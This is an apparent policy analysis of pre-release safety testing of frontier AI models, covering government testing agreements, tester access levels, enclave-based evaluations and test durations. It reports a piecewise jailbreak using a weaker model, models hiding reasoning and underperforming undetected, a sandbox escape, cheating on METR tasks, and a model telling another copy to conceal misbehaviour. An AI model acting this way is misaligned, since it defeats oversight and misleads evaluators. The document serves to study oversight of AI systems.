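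Google's best defence on timing is that the March version was a trial and the real release was the finished model in June, which UK AISI may well have tested beforehand. This defence is weak because the March version was free and anyone could have used it for help with a cyber-attack. A company that can decide which version counts as the release can keep almost any promise to test before release, which explains why the lawmakers' first demand concerned the meaning of deployment.

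PauseAI accuses Google of violating the spirit of the Seoul commitment to assess risks before deployment, and of explicitly violating the commitment to explain how governments take part. The second accusation is stronger because Google did not respond when a journalist asked it directly, though it might now argue that its answer to TIME was the explanation, since the commitment has no deadline. The accusation about testing is weaker because the Seoul text asks companies to consider outside results only "as appropriate", and Google never clearly promised that a government would see each model before release.

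That spring, OpenAI also published the system card for its Deep Research tool weeks after launch and released GPT-4.1 without a safety report, on the grounds that it was not a frontier model. Gemini 2.5 Pro was Google's best model, so Google could not give the same reason. The o1 test had shown a few months earlier that a company could let two governments examine a flagship model before releasing it.

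### Google's agreements with UK AISI and CAISI

In December 2025 Google DeepMind signed a memorandum of understanding with UK AISI, which is mainly a research agreement. Isaac and Larter say the two sides will share models, data and ideas, publish jointly, and study three subjects: how to monitor a model's chain of thought, how models affect people socially and emotionally, and what AI might do to the economy.

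The post also contains Google's broadest claim about government testing, that it has worked with UK AISI since November 2023 "to test our most capable models". This is probably true, but Google doesn't say when the tests took place. The claim would cover Gemini 2.5 Pro, which the institute received only after its release. Isaac and Larter also don't promise that UK AISI will see future models before customers do. The post came out less than four months after the lawmakers' letter, and such a promise would have addressed their central complaint.

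The agreement with CAISI is more directly about testing. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and Elon Musk's company xAI on 5 May 2026. The agreements let CAISI evaluate models before release and again afterward, and do related research. CAISI's staff can work in classified settings, which matters because evaluators can't ask some questions on an ordinary company server, such as whether a model knows secrets about nuclear weapons design. Evaluators from other parts of government can take part and give feedback through the TRAINS Taskforce, a group of national security experts.

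NIST adds that developers "frequently" give CAISI models with reduced or removed safeguards, but Google's agreement may not give CAISI a right to them. NIST also says that the agreements "enable" testing before release, but it doesn't say that Google must submit every model or wait for the results. The announcement doesn't include the text of the agreements, so outsiders can't check whether Google's terms match those of OpenAI and Anthropic.

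OpenAI and Anthropic had to renegotiate their 2024 agreements at about the same time, to fit the priorities of the Trump administration's AI Action Plan. According to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models*, every major American developer of frontier models now takes part in voluntary evaluations before release. So Google has formally caught up with OpenAI and Anthropic, but it lacks their 20 months of practice, and testers learn a good deal from seeing several generations of one company's models.

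The US institute may have tested some Gemini models before May 2026, because a company can share a model without a standing agreement. CAISI says it has completed more than 40 evaluations, some on models that are still unreleased, but NIST's announcement does not list them.

CAISI is independent of the companies but less independent of politics. Its director, Chris Fall, replaced Collin Burns, a former OpenAI and Anthropic researcher who lost the job after four days. The Washington Post reported that White House officials were worried about Burns's ties to Anthropic, which was then in a dispute with the administration. The center also has no permanent basis in law. Lawmakers have drafted bills to give it one, but none had passed by the time of the agreements. A future commerce secretary could shrink the center or change its task, so Google's agreement depends on the administration's continued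 interest in it. NIST also lists a clear view of "the state of international AI competition" among the purposes of the agreements, which is separate from judging whether a model is safe to release.

### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

At the beginning of June 2026, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which asks AI companies to give the government up to 30 days to assess frontier models before release (Cameron, 2026, *Trump's new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration's stance*). A month earlier, the press had reported that the administration was considering making such reviews compulsory, prompted by Anthropic's Mythos model, but the order made them voluntary. According to Tech Times' *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026), the order concerns early access for national security agencies to the models most capable of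 hacking, and gives the government no authority to approve or block a launch.

The US government used export controls to restrict access to two Anthropic models days after their release. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June, according to VPNCentral's *Anthropic Blocks Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Access After US Government Directive*. On 12 June a directive ordered it to suspend access to both models for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that a US official confirmed the Commerce Department had sent the letter. Anthropic couldn't reliably tell its users' nationalities in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone but kept its other models available.

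Anthropic says in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) that in the weeks before Fable 5's launch, the US government, UK AISI, several private organisations and its own staff spent thousands of hours in total trying to break the model's safeguards. None found a universal jailbreak. Anthropic doesn't give the governments' share of those hours or name the US agency involved, though it was probably CAISI.

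The directive apparently arose from a jailbreak that somebody showed the government. The letter included no details, so the only public account of the technique comes from Anthropic, which had an incentive to play it down. The company says the technique amounted to asking Fable to read a particular body of code and fix its flaws, and that the vulnerabilities found in the demonstration it reviewed were few, minor, already known, and within the ability of other public models, including GPT-5.5, to find. Anthropic said that all of the industry's current safeguards are vulnerable to narrow jailbreaks of this kind, and argued that recalling models because of them would halt nearly all new releases.

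That argument is persuasive if the demonstration was all the government had. Officials may have had more, since they gave Anthropic their evidence only verbally and cited national security. But the dispute shows that a good test result before launch gives a company little protection. Testers can spend a few weeks on a model and find no universal jailbreak, and someone else can still find a narrow one on the third day after release. The Commerce Department, which houses CAISI, acted against a model that the US government had helped to test. Nobody has disclosed whether the earlier results affected its decision.

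The law firm Greenberg Traurig, in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, called the directive an escalation in the use of export controls on frontier AI models. The directive changed the government's role more than the executive order did. Until then, the American institute had tested models and given its opinion, and the company had decided what to do, as OpenAI did with o1. With the directive, another part of the same department used a legal power unrelated to evaluation to override a company's decision. Anthropic said that it does want the government to be able to block unsafe models, but through a transparent statutory process based on technical facts.

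Most of UK AISI's staff are presumably not American, so the directive as worded also barred them from a model they had been testing a few weeks before. An equivalent order on a Gemini model would be at least as awkward for Google, because its AI laboratory is headquartered in London and would have to lock many of its own researchers out of their work. This gives Google a practical reason to inform the US government early.

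### The unpublished review process and Gemini 4 Argon

The suspension was brief. Hürriyet Daily News' *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns* reports that Washington has since set up a voluntary process for vetting the most powerful models before release. Trump had signed the order calling for that process about ten days before the directive, so the Fable affair more likely gave companies a reason to take the process seriously than led to its creation.

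Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett (2026), in *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models*, reported on 5 August that the White House's plan to vet AI models would exempt cheaper "open" models. The report came a day after the White House met leading technology companies. The administration finalised the framework that month, asking companies to share previews of powerful new models with the government before releasing them to the public, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*.

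The White House had not published the framework as of mid-October. Tucker (2026), in *The government's AI guardrails are taking shape behind closed doors*, wrote in August that many details of the process were confidential even though it could influence how companies develop advanced AI. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported in September that the framework had still not been released. The public therefore does not know which models it covers or what happens when the government dislikes a result.

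*The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) calls the arrangement a "de facto" licensing system. Formally this goes too far, since the order is voluntary and a company can still launch a model without a review. But after June every developer knew that the Commerce Department could shut down a new model within days, and a company that had skipped the review would be in a poor position to complain. That threat makes the review much less voluntary in practice, although it is hard to tell how much weight companies give it without seeing how the government treats one that declines.

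Conner also asks whether the framework stops companies from sharing models with foreign governments. If it does, UK AISI could lose pre-release access to American models. All three companies would then lose a tester, and Google would lose the government institute it has worked with longest.

Gemini 4 Argon was the first flagship model Google introduced under the new process. At the end of September 2026, Google announced that it would at first offer Argon only to a vetted group of cybersecurity experts, to keep hackers from misusing it. The company said it was voluntarily giving the US government early access and would gather feedback from testers before a wide release, Hürriyet Daily News reports. The day before the announcement, Trump hosted Google's Sundar Pichai, Anthropic's Dario Amodei and other executives at the White House, where they signed a voluntary accord on policing the risks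 of their own systems.

This confirms that Google offered Argon to the US government before general release, but not that the government completed a review or that anyone at CAISI took part. Google may have provided the model under its May 2026 agreement, the new framework or both. Google also used the present tense, so the government may have received Argon at the same time as the vetted experts, who are in some sense customers.

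In March 2025, Google released its model to the public before giving it to a government institute. With Argon, it gave the government access before the public release. It is unclear whether UK AISI also had early access. Google's Argon safety report refers to outsiders as either independent testers or other third parties, and a government institute could fall under either heading.

### The record for each release

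The table shows what companies and governments have disclosed about each model. "Not named" means the known accounts mention no test by that government before release, though there may have been one. "Not checked" again means only that the table leaves the question open.

| Company | Model | UK AISI before release | US government before release |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | o1 | Yes | Yes |
| | GPT-5 | Yes | Yes, CAISI |
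| | GPT-5.5 | Yes | Yes, CAISI |
| | GPT-5.6 | Yes | Not checked |
| | GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra | Not checked | Not checked |
| Anthropic | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Yes | Not named |
| | Claude Opus 4.7 | Yes | Not named |
| | Claude Fable 5 | Yes, safeguards | Yes, safeguards (agency not named) |
| | Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 | Not checked | Not checked |
| Google | Gemini 2.5 Pro | No, only after release | Not named |
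| | Gemini 3 Pro | Probably had early access | Not named |
| | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Not named | Not named |
| | Gemini 4 Argon | Not established | Early access (agency not named) |
| | Gemini 4 Carbon | Not established | Not established |

OpenAI's row for GPT-5.5 is the strongest in the table because OpenAI published which institute tested what. OpenAI also says testers had early checkpoints, so the institutes probably had a chance to find problems while the company could still fix them.

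Anthropic's record of testing with UK AISI is steady, but its record with CAISI has gaps. These are surprising because Anthropic signed an agreement with the US institute in 2024. Its dispute with the administration may partly explain the gap for Claude Opus 4.7. In March 2026 the Pentagon designated the company a supply chain risk after it refused to relax its limits on autonomous weapons, and the two sides went to court. But Anthropic renegotiated its agreement with CAISI, and the US government worked on Fable 5 before its launch. It is at least as likely that CAISI tested some of these models and that the Future of Life Institute, whose tables supply the entries, missed this.

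Google's November 2025 launch announcement for Gemini 3 Pro apparently listed UK AISI among the bodies that had early access. That would be an improvement on Gemini 2.5 Pro, which the institute could access only after release, but it would not show what the institute did with the access. Google's longer report on Gemini 3 Pro does not name the testers, so readers cannot tell whether any of the results in it came from a government.

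The evidence that government institutes tested Gemini 3.1 Pro is weaker still. Google's survey answer named three testers, all private, although the question gave the company an obvious place to mention UK AISI. The list was incomplete, so UK AISI may have tested the model without being named. OpenAI named both institutes in its answer to the same question. A company has little reason to hide a government test that it can advertise, so most likely neither institute had a substantial part in testing Gemini 3.1 Pro before its release in February 2026.

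One innocent explanation is that Google treated Gemini 3.1 Pro as an update of a model that UK AISI had already seen. Government institutes have limited staff, and it would be sensible for them to focus on bigger changes. This explanation is harder to accept because Google has not given it, and because OpenAI brought in UK AISI for both GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6.

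## What testers are allowed to use

An institute or private tester that gets a model early can still use only the version and information the company chooses to share. The Future of Life Institute's survey sorts access into five levels, from the product customers get up to direct access to the model's weights or activations. Weights are the numbers, set during training, that determine how the model behaves. Activations are the numbers the model computes while working on a prompt.

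### What a tester can conclude at each level

Suppose a biologist asks an unreleased model how to make a dangerous virus spread more easily and gets no useful answer. A filter may have blocked the reply, the model may have refused because of its training, or it may lack the knowledge.

A biologist testing only the public version can't tell whether a model failed because it lacks the knowledge or because its safeguards held it back. The test still shows whether the finished product would help someone who tried about as hard, which is what matters when the test is of the safeguards themselves. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) reports that a contractor, Trajectory Labs, spent about 74 hours trying to get Claude Fable 5.1 to write cyber-attacks before the model's release in September 2026. It got no complete attack from Fable 5.1 alone, but in four sessions it obtained a working one by asking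 Fable for harmless-looking pieces and having a weaker model supply the critical steps. Trajectory Labs would have had no reason to try this with the safeguards off.

But that test is weak evidence of what the model can do. When Anthropic tested the same underlying model with its safeguards off, the model wrote full exploits (programs that take advantage of a software flaw) in 245 of 250 trials on the Firefox browser.

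If the company switches the filters off and the biologist still gets a refusal, the model's own training could be the cause. The refusal therefore proves very little about whether the model has the knowledge, which a correct answer would prove. Vague answers, like those GPT-5.5 gave SecureBio, are the hardest to interpret because they could come from caution or from a lack of knowledge. The biologist can try jailbreaks, but then the result depends partly on the biologist's skill at jailbreaking.

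A helpful-only model largely solves this problem, because it has no filters and hasn't been trained to refuse. If it answers the virus question correctly, the public version withheld an answer it could have given, and the public's protection depends on the safeguards. If it tries and gets the biology wrong, the most likely explanation is that it lacks the knowledge. The biologist still can't rule out that the model deliberately underperformed, or that better prompts would have produced a better answer.

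Helpful-only testing also can't show how the released model behaves, since customers never get the helpful-only version. Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues argue in *Mind the Mitigation Gap* that companies must therefore test models both before and after adding safeguards, and found that most reported only one or the other. In their tests, GPT-4o had strong dangerous abilities and also complied with many harmful requests, a combination that neither kind of test would reveal alone. They recommend that government agencies get the version without safeguards.

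At the next level, testers can fine-tune the model, which means training it further on their own examples. They could remove any remaining tendency to refuse requests or teach the model an unfamiliar kind of task. This is a good imitation of what a thief could do with stolen weights. It can also mislead, because if a tester trains a model on virology papers, the results may reflect what it learned from the papers rather than what it could do before.

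Testers with access to a model's internals can look for things that don't appear in its output, such as signs that it has recognised a test. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026), a technical report by Google and several partners, lists work that requires the model's weights, including probing activations and altering them to steer the model. It adds that usually only evaluators with deep ties to the developer, such as its own employees, get this access. Even with it, a probe may fail to detect deception that is present.

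### The level each company reports

OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute that the deepest access any outside tester had to GPT-5.5 was a helpful-only or base model with no filters. It had given the same answer for GPT-5 but had also ticked the two weaker levels of access, so different tests of that model probably used different versions. OpenAI did not specify in either answer which testers had which version, so possibly only one outside tester of GPT-5.5 had a helpful-only model.

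Google reported giving one level less access. At most, testers of Gemini 3.1 Pro got the model with the safety filters for their own field turned off, so a cyber tester may still have run into the biology filters. This is sensible security, because few testers need every filter off, but the biologist in the example still can't tell whether the model is refusing or lacks the knowledge.

Google gave the same level of access, filters off, for Gemini 2.5 Pro in the earlier round. In both rounds, every other company for which the Institute recorded a level reported deeper access, either helpful-only or base. These companies were OpenAI, xAI and the Chinese developer Z.ai in 2025, and OpenAI and Meta in 2026.

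How much this matters depends on how often Gemini refuses when its filters are off, and Google gives no figure in its answer. Google's testers lose little if refusals are rare, but common refusals could help explain reassuring results, such as the finding that Gemini 3 Pro was of little use to untrained people in weapons scenarios. Google may also give governments more access than it gives private firms. Its May 2026 agreement with CAISI came after Gemini 3.1 Pro, and NIST says developers often provide CAISI with models that have reduced safeguards.

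Anthropic did not answer the Future of Life Institute's survey question for Claude Opus 4.7, so the institute relied on the system card. UK AISI used a pre-release checkpoint for cyber tests and an unreleased checkpoint for tests of misaligned behaviour, and ran the second with and without reasoning. These details don't show whether either checkpoint was helpful-only.

Anthropic says in the card for Fable 5.1 and its less restricted counterpart, Mythos 5.1, that outside evaluators test different versions of the model, "for example with harmlessness training, without it, or both", and that their input contributes to the company's launch decisions. A version without harmlessness training is, in effect, a helpful-only model, so Anthropic's stated practice now matches OpenAI's. The statement is general and does not refer to a particular tester.

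Anthropic also declined to let UK AISI test Mythos 5.1 before release, according to *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* (Ticong, 2026). People familiar with the matter told the Financial Times that the refusal caused concern inside the institute and the British government. It is unclear whether the White House's new vetting framework played any part in the decision. The refusal broke a steady record of pre-release access, which shows that past access does not guarantee a tester future access.

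We have less information about access to the newest models, and we did not check what level of access outsiders had to OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes internal and external jailbreak testing, and work with Gray Swan on prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material the model reads. Astra is the first model OpenAI has rated "Critical" for cyber ability. OpenAI now encrypts its checkpoints and isolates them more strictly, and it tightened its controls after its agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face during a cyber test. These are good reasons to be careful about sending outsiders a version that refuses nothing, though OpenAI could still give them access on its own computers.

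The testers' level of access is not established for Gemini 4 Argon or for Gemini 4 Carbon, the flagship that Google launched in late October (Deutscher, 2026, *Google debuts flagship Gemini 4 Carbon model with cybersecurity upgrades*). Google may have moved up to helpful-only access with either model. The last firm evidence is for Gemini 3.1 Pro, where Google was one level behind OpenAI.

| Terms of access | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.7 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
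|---|---|---|---|
| Deepest version of the model | Helpful-only or base, no filters | Not stated | Filters off in the tester's field |
| Chain of thought | For testers who need it | Full, for UK AISI | Not stated |
| Query limits | Above the public limit, but capped | Not stated | Above the public limit, but capped |
| Logging of testers' work | None on request, where feasible | Not stated | None, unless the tester agrees to share |
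| Inside information | Safeguard designs, for UK AISI | Not stated | Not stated |

### Reading the model's reasoning

Chain-of-thought access can accompany any of the five levels. It is most useful after a wrong answer. If the helpful-only model fails the virus question, the biologist can read its reasoning and see whether it got the biology wrong or worked out the right answer and then gave a different one.

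OpenAI shares the chain of thought with evaluators who require it. Anthropic showed it to UK AISI for Opus 4.7 and later to METR for Mythos 5.1. Google did not mention it in its survey answers for its two models, although its testers may have had it.

Access to a model's chain of thought is less useful to testers than it was a year ago. OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra can control its chain of thought better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and is less likely to put incriminating information there. In adversarial tests where OpenAI's staff told Astra to evade their monitors, it could deliberately underperform without being detected, though OpenAI found that it broke safety restrictions less often than Sol overall. Anthropic likewise ranks Mythos 5.1 among the best models it has tested at controlling what appears in its reasoning.

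Testers should therefore be less reassured when they find nothing suspicious in Astra's reasoning. OpenAI similarly concludes that auditors need techniques that go beyond the chain of thought. The obvious candidate is examining a model's activations. Anthropic analyses the internals of its own models, including Mythos 5.1. But in both rounds of the survey, neither OpenAI nor Google reported giving any outsider activations, weights or the chance to retrain a model, and Anthropic did not answer. Under the Code of Practice, evaluators should get access to activations where appropriate, so all three companies have room to improve.

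### Query limits, logging and inside information

OpenAI and Google both said that testers could send more requests than the public or business customers but still faced caps, such as a maximum number per minute or per day. Google added that it adapts the quota to each tester's needs.

A biologist typing questions will rarely reach such a cap, but a firm running an automated attack might. 10a Labs, an Anthropic contractor, sent more than 6,700 prompts to Fable 5.1. The outside test of harmful manipulation on Gemini 3 Pro used about 75,000 prompts, so Google's caps evidently allowed large tests. The survey answers don't give the caps as numbers, so it is impossible to say which company's are higher.

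The companies differ more on logging, where Google's stated practice is the best of the three. Google doesn't log or keep testers' prompts or the model's answers unless a tester agrees to share them to help Google assess and reduce risks. OpenAI offers to keep nothing if a tester asks and it is technically feasible, but warns that this isn't always possible before a release. Anthropic has said on its transparency hub that external evaluations run without data retention, according to the Future of Life Institute's 2025 comparison, but the 2026 entry for Opus 4.7 gives no terms.

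Logging matters because good test questions are hard to write and lose their value if they leak. A company that stores them may accidentally train its next model on them, and that model will then score well because it has already seen the questions. Trask and colleagues cite a study that found strong evidence of such leaks in about half of 31 models. However, zero logging makes it harder for a company to notice if somebody misuses an unfiltered model or steals a tester's password.

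OpenAI has disclosed the most inside information. It gave UK AISI prototypes of GPT-5.5's safeguards, the design of its monitoring system, its policy on biological content, and the monitoring models' chains of thought. This lets the institute look for weak points directly, whereas an ordinary attacker would have to guess how the system works. An attack that succeeds with this help makes the immediate danger to the public look greater than it is, but it gives OpenAI a chance to fix the weakness before somebody else finds it. Google mentions nothing comparable for Gemini in its survey answers.

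### What METR says about its access

Most of this evidence comes from the companies. Testers' own accounts are better evidence, since a tester knows what it asked for and didn't get. METR published its full report on GPT-5, including a section on what access METR had, so readers don't have to rely on OpenAI's summary.

An outside tester may depend heavily on what the company tells it. In the system card for Anthropic's Mythos 5.1, METR says that its assessment of whether the model could automate AI research relied primarily on its background knowledge of earlier models and trends and on information from Anthropic. Anthropic supplied the model's scores on 212 benchmarks, answered a questionnaire and let METR interview a member of staff who studies the subject. METR also used another source that it isn't allowed to disclose.

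Anthropic gave METR access to the model through an interface for 10 business days, with the model's reasoning visible, and METR ran three supplementary tasks. The first asked the model to carry out an open-ended research project and write it up. The second was a cheaper version of a popular contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. The third tested how well the model judges conceptual arguments.

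Mythos 5.1 did far better on the training contest than Claude Fable 5 and Claude Opus 5, but METR thought it plausible that Anthropic had optimised the model's training for tasks like that one. Information about the relevant training data might have let METR settle the question. METR concluded that the model probably couldn't fully and reliably automate research projects lasting several weeks. It stressed that it wasn't checking whether Anthropic had complied with its own thresholds.

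Anthropic gave METR an interview with staff and 212 benchmark scores, which is more background than OpenAI or Google reports giving any private tester. But METR could not check most of that material itself in two weeks, so its conclusion could be wrong if Anthropic's numbers are wrong.

Deep access also carries some risk for testers. During outside testing, one of Anthropic's partners saw Mythos 5.1 exploit a flaw in its sandbox, the sealed environment meant to contain it, and read files outside it. Anthropic rated the incident low severity.

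### Google's double-blind pilot

Testers usually have to trust a company's promise not to keep their prompts. In August 2026 Google announced a trial of a method that relies less on trust. *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) describes it as a test in which the evaluator can't see the model's weights and Google can't see the evaluator's prompts.

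The method depends on a secure enclave, a protected area of a computer chip that encrypts everything in its memory. The chip's manufacturer builds a secret key into it, and the chip uses this to sign a fingerprint of the software it is running. Both sides can check the fingerprint before they send anything. As Trask and colleagues explain it, the procedure then runs roughly as follows:

1. The company can supply a mock version of the model, so that the evaluator can write and debug its test code.
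2. Google sends in the weights and the evaluator sends in its questions, both encrypted.
3. Each side reviews the other's code and approves it. Either may black out secret parts, provided the enclave confirms that those parts use only approved operations that can't send data out.
4. The enclave runs the test, releases the results to whoever the two sides agreed should have them, and shuts down.

Two evaluators tested Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. AVERI, a research institute that works on auditing AI, used questions from AILuminate, a safety benchmark made by the industry group MLCommons. MLCommons had held these questions back so that no model had ever processed them. They covered weapons, cyber-attacks, hate speech, self-harm and violent crime, and AVERI's staff graded the answers themselves. Singapore's AI Safety Institute used private questions designed to draw out content that would be harmful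 in Singapore.

Anthropic had tried the idea earlier on a much smaller scale, in a 2024 trial with UK AISI and OpenMined, the nonprofit that makes the software. According to *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies* (2025), the evaluation took under two hours once the materials were in the enclave. But the model was GPT-2, which anyone can download, and the biology questions were also public. OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* treats the 2024 trial as useful practice and the Google pilot as the real milestone, because in the pilot both sides had confidential material to protect.

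The pilot still left Google in a stronger position than "double-blind" suggests. The enclave ran on Google's cloud, and Google's services signed and verified the proof of what software was running. Some of the code that ran Gemini was proprietary, and rewriting it would have taken too much engineering, so nobody outside Google could inspect all of it. AVERI knowingly accepted this. Trask and colleagues disclose these weaknesses and plan to revisit them.

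The pilot also doesn't show that Google let outsiders test a new flagship before release. Flash Lite is a small, cheap model from a generation that Google had followed with Gemini 3 Pro nine months earlier. It ran on a single graphics chip, while a flagship would need many chips working together, a setup that Trask and colleagues leave for future work. Their report shows that the procedure works, but it gives no scores for Gemini, so it isn't evidence about the model's safety.

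The evaluators also got no deeper look at the model than other testers do. They submitted questions and received answers, and the method kept the questions confidential. That helps a government institute whose questions are classified, or one like UK AISI, which keeps many of its hacking challenges private. In principle, an enclave could also let outsiders run approved tests on a model's activations without getting a copy of the weights, which would address Google's main weakness on access. Trask and colleagues say the main obstacle, once computing cost, is now the time people spend on legal agreements and code review. A tester with two or three weeks before a launch has little time for either.

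## How long testers get and when they get it

In its Summer 2026 survey, the Future of Life Institute asked companies for the longest continuous access that any one outside tester had. OpenAI chose two to three weeks for GPT-5.5, as it had for GPT-5. Google chose the same range for Gemini 3.1 Pro, after reporting three to five weeks for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Anthropic left the question blank for Claude Opus 4.7.

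OpenAI and Google both gave testers at most three weeks, or 15 business days, which is at least a quarter less than the 20 business days the Code of Practice suggests for most risks. The 20 days are not a strict minimum, and Google could argue that Gemini 3.1 Pro needed less time because it was an update. But longer tests are evidently possible, since xAI told the Future of Life Institute in 2025 that a tester of Grok-4 had more than five weeks, though it didn't name the tester.

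### What the longest period hides

Suppose a company gives three testers 21, 7 and 3 days with a new model. Its correct answer to the Institute would be "more than two weeks", although two of the testers had a week or less and the average was just over 10 days. A company that gave all three testers 15 days would give the same answer, although it provided 45 days in total rather than 31. A company that gave each of them 14 days would have to choose a lower band, although its total of 42 days is also more than the first company's.

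The answer also leaves out which tester had the most time. If a firm testing jailbreaks had the 21 days and the biology laboratory had 3 days, the company has learned little from outsiders about the model's biological weapons risks.

Something similar probably happened with GPT-5.5. *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, by miclchen, quotes a passage of the system card saying that SecureBio tested the model for eight days, from 2 to 9 April 2026. Some other tester must have had the two to three weeks that OpenAI reported, but OpenAI didn't tell the Institute which one.

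### Dated test periods

The table lists test periods that companies or testers have stated. All except the Mythos 5.1 entry come from a list that miclchen, a Substack writer, compiled with an AI model and spot-checked. The list may contain mistakes, but it quotes the system card or METR report behind nearly every figure.

| Company | Model and release | Tester | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | o1-preview, September 2024 | METR | 6 days |
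| | GPT-4.5, February 2025 | METR | 7 days |
| | o3 and o4-mini, April 2025 | METR | 15 days (OpenAI) or three weeks (METR) |
| | GPT-5, August 2025 | METR | Three weeks |
| | GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, November 2025 | METR | Two weeks |
| | GPT-5.5, April 2026 | SecureBio | 8 days |
| Anthropic | Claude 3.7 Sonnet, February 2025 | METR | About a week |
| | Claude Sonnet 4.5, September 2025 | UK AISI | 7 days at most |
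| | Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | UK AISI | 8 days |
| | | CAISI | One week |
| | Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | UK AISI | 3 working days |
| | | CAISI | One week |
| | Claude Mythos 5.1, 2026 | METR | 10 business days |
| Google | Gemini 1.5 Pro, February 2024 | Not named | "A number of weeks" |

The two figures for o3 may describe the same period, since three weeks contain 15 working days.

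Before Mythos 5.1, Anthropic's testers in the table had about a week or less, while OpenAI gave METR two to three weeks with its models from April to November 2025. UK AISI received an early version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 22 September 2025 and had at most seven days with it before Anthropic released the model on 29 September. Stein and colleagues, in a paper quoted by miclchen, put the time for both UK AISI and Apollo Research at under a week. Anthropic described the arrangement as "fairly short notice".

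Apollo Research had even more trouble with Claude Opus 4.6. It received checkpoints on 24 and 26 January 2026, and the model launched on 5 February. Apollo expected to need significant time to develop further experiments, so it declined to give a formal assessment. Anthropic later gave METR 10 business days with Mythos 5.1, which is better but still half of what the Code suggests. The table also supplies missing information about the testing of Anthropic's models by CAISI, the US institute. CAISI tested Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6, so it may well have tested Opus 4.7 too.

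According to *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026), testers with one to three weeks can run existing tests and basic attacks, which uncover obvious weaknesses, but they usually can't design new tests, build the software that lets a model show its full ability, or repeat tests that went wrong. The paper recommends at least 20 business days even for minor updates. It also suggests that a company can partly make up for a short test by giving testers more information, as Anthropic did when it sent METR its benchmark scores for Mythos 5.1.

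METR's test of GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026 needed repeating. METR measures software tasks by how long a skilled person would take to do them, and estimates the task length at which a model succeeds half the time. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same setup, for example by extracting hidden source code that contained the expected answer. METR (2026) estimated about 11 hours if it counted cheating as failure, 71 hours if it discarded those attempts, and over 270 hours if it counted them as successes. It considered none of these figures robust. METR believes that the wording of its tasks can affect how often a model cheats, so rewriting and rerunning them might have narrowed the range, but testers rarely have time for that before a launch.

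Google's testers may have had more time than Anthropic's, but the evidence is thin. miclchen found only one stated period for a Google model, the "number of weeks" that outsiders had with Gemini 1.5 Pro, and Google's two survey answers are ranges without dates. The longer range, three to five weeks for Gemini 2.5 Pro, probably came before the finished model in June, not before the public first had access. The Institute recorded that testers used a version called "Preview 05-06", a label that suggests 6 May 2025. The public had been using an earlier version since 25 March, before UK AISI got the model.

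Test periods seem to have shrunk since the first powerful chatbots. OpenAI began recruiting outside experts for GPT-4 in August 2022, seven months before its launch. For GPT-4o, experts had access for about two and a half months before the launch in May 2024. No tester of a later model in the table had more than about three weeks. The GPT-4 and GPT-4o experts were mostly individual specialists who tried out the model, so their work is not strictly comparable with METR's.

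### How much time is left to act on the findings

A company can act on testers' findings only if they arrive before the launch. METR finished its tests of o1-preview three days before the release. It received its first GPT-5 checkpoint on 10 July 2025 and gave OpenAI preliminary results on 1 August, six days before the release. UK AISI had eight days with Claude Opus 4.5, starting on 13 November, so it finished about four days before the launch.

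A few days are enough to adjust a safety filter or postpone a launch, but hardly enough to retrain a model and test it again. The British lawmakers asked in 2025 for the dates of testers' work, but Google has not published any, so the public cannot tell how much time the company had to respond to their findings.

One possible remedy is to let outside groups assess models during training, which OpenAI has announced it will do, Constantin (2026) reported in September in *OpenAI will let outside groups test its models during training*. OpenAI named no partner and set no terms of access, so the announcement is only a statement of intent. METR has already separated some of its work from launches. Its *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists two rounds of risk assessment, in February to March and August to October 2026, alongside its evaluations of particular models. Regular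 rounds remove the launch deadline, though a company could still release a model between rounds.

### Use inside the company

"Before release" can mean before staff start using the model widely, before a limited group of customers gets it, or before it is available to everyone. OpenAI told the Institute that outside tests of GPT-5 and GPT-5.5 ended after broad internal deployment, which the Institute defines as many teams having the model for normal work. Google and Anthropic did not answer the Institute's question about this timing for their Summer 2026 models. Meta said its outside tests ended before broad internal use.

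The order matters little for a risk such as terrorists asking for help with a virus, because they can't use the model until it is public. It matters a lot for loss of control, because a model that tried to copy itself or sabotage research would have its best opportunity inside the company, with access to internal code and computers. OpenAI acknowledged in its survey answer that a highly capable hacking model with such tendencies "could plausibly succeed". It also described a system that monitors its internal coding agents.

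Internal use can also help outside testers. OpenAI told METR about incidents from its own use of GPT-5.6 Sol, including some in which the model tried to instruct another copy to conceal evidence of misbehaviour. METR found it reassuring that OpenAI had detected and shared these incidents, which it could not have learned about if METR had finished testing before staff started using the model. It is probably sensible to run some outside tests before broad internal use and others during it.

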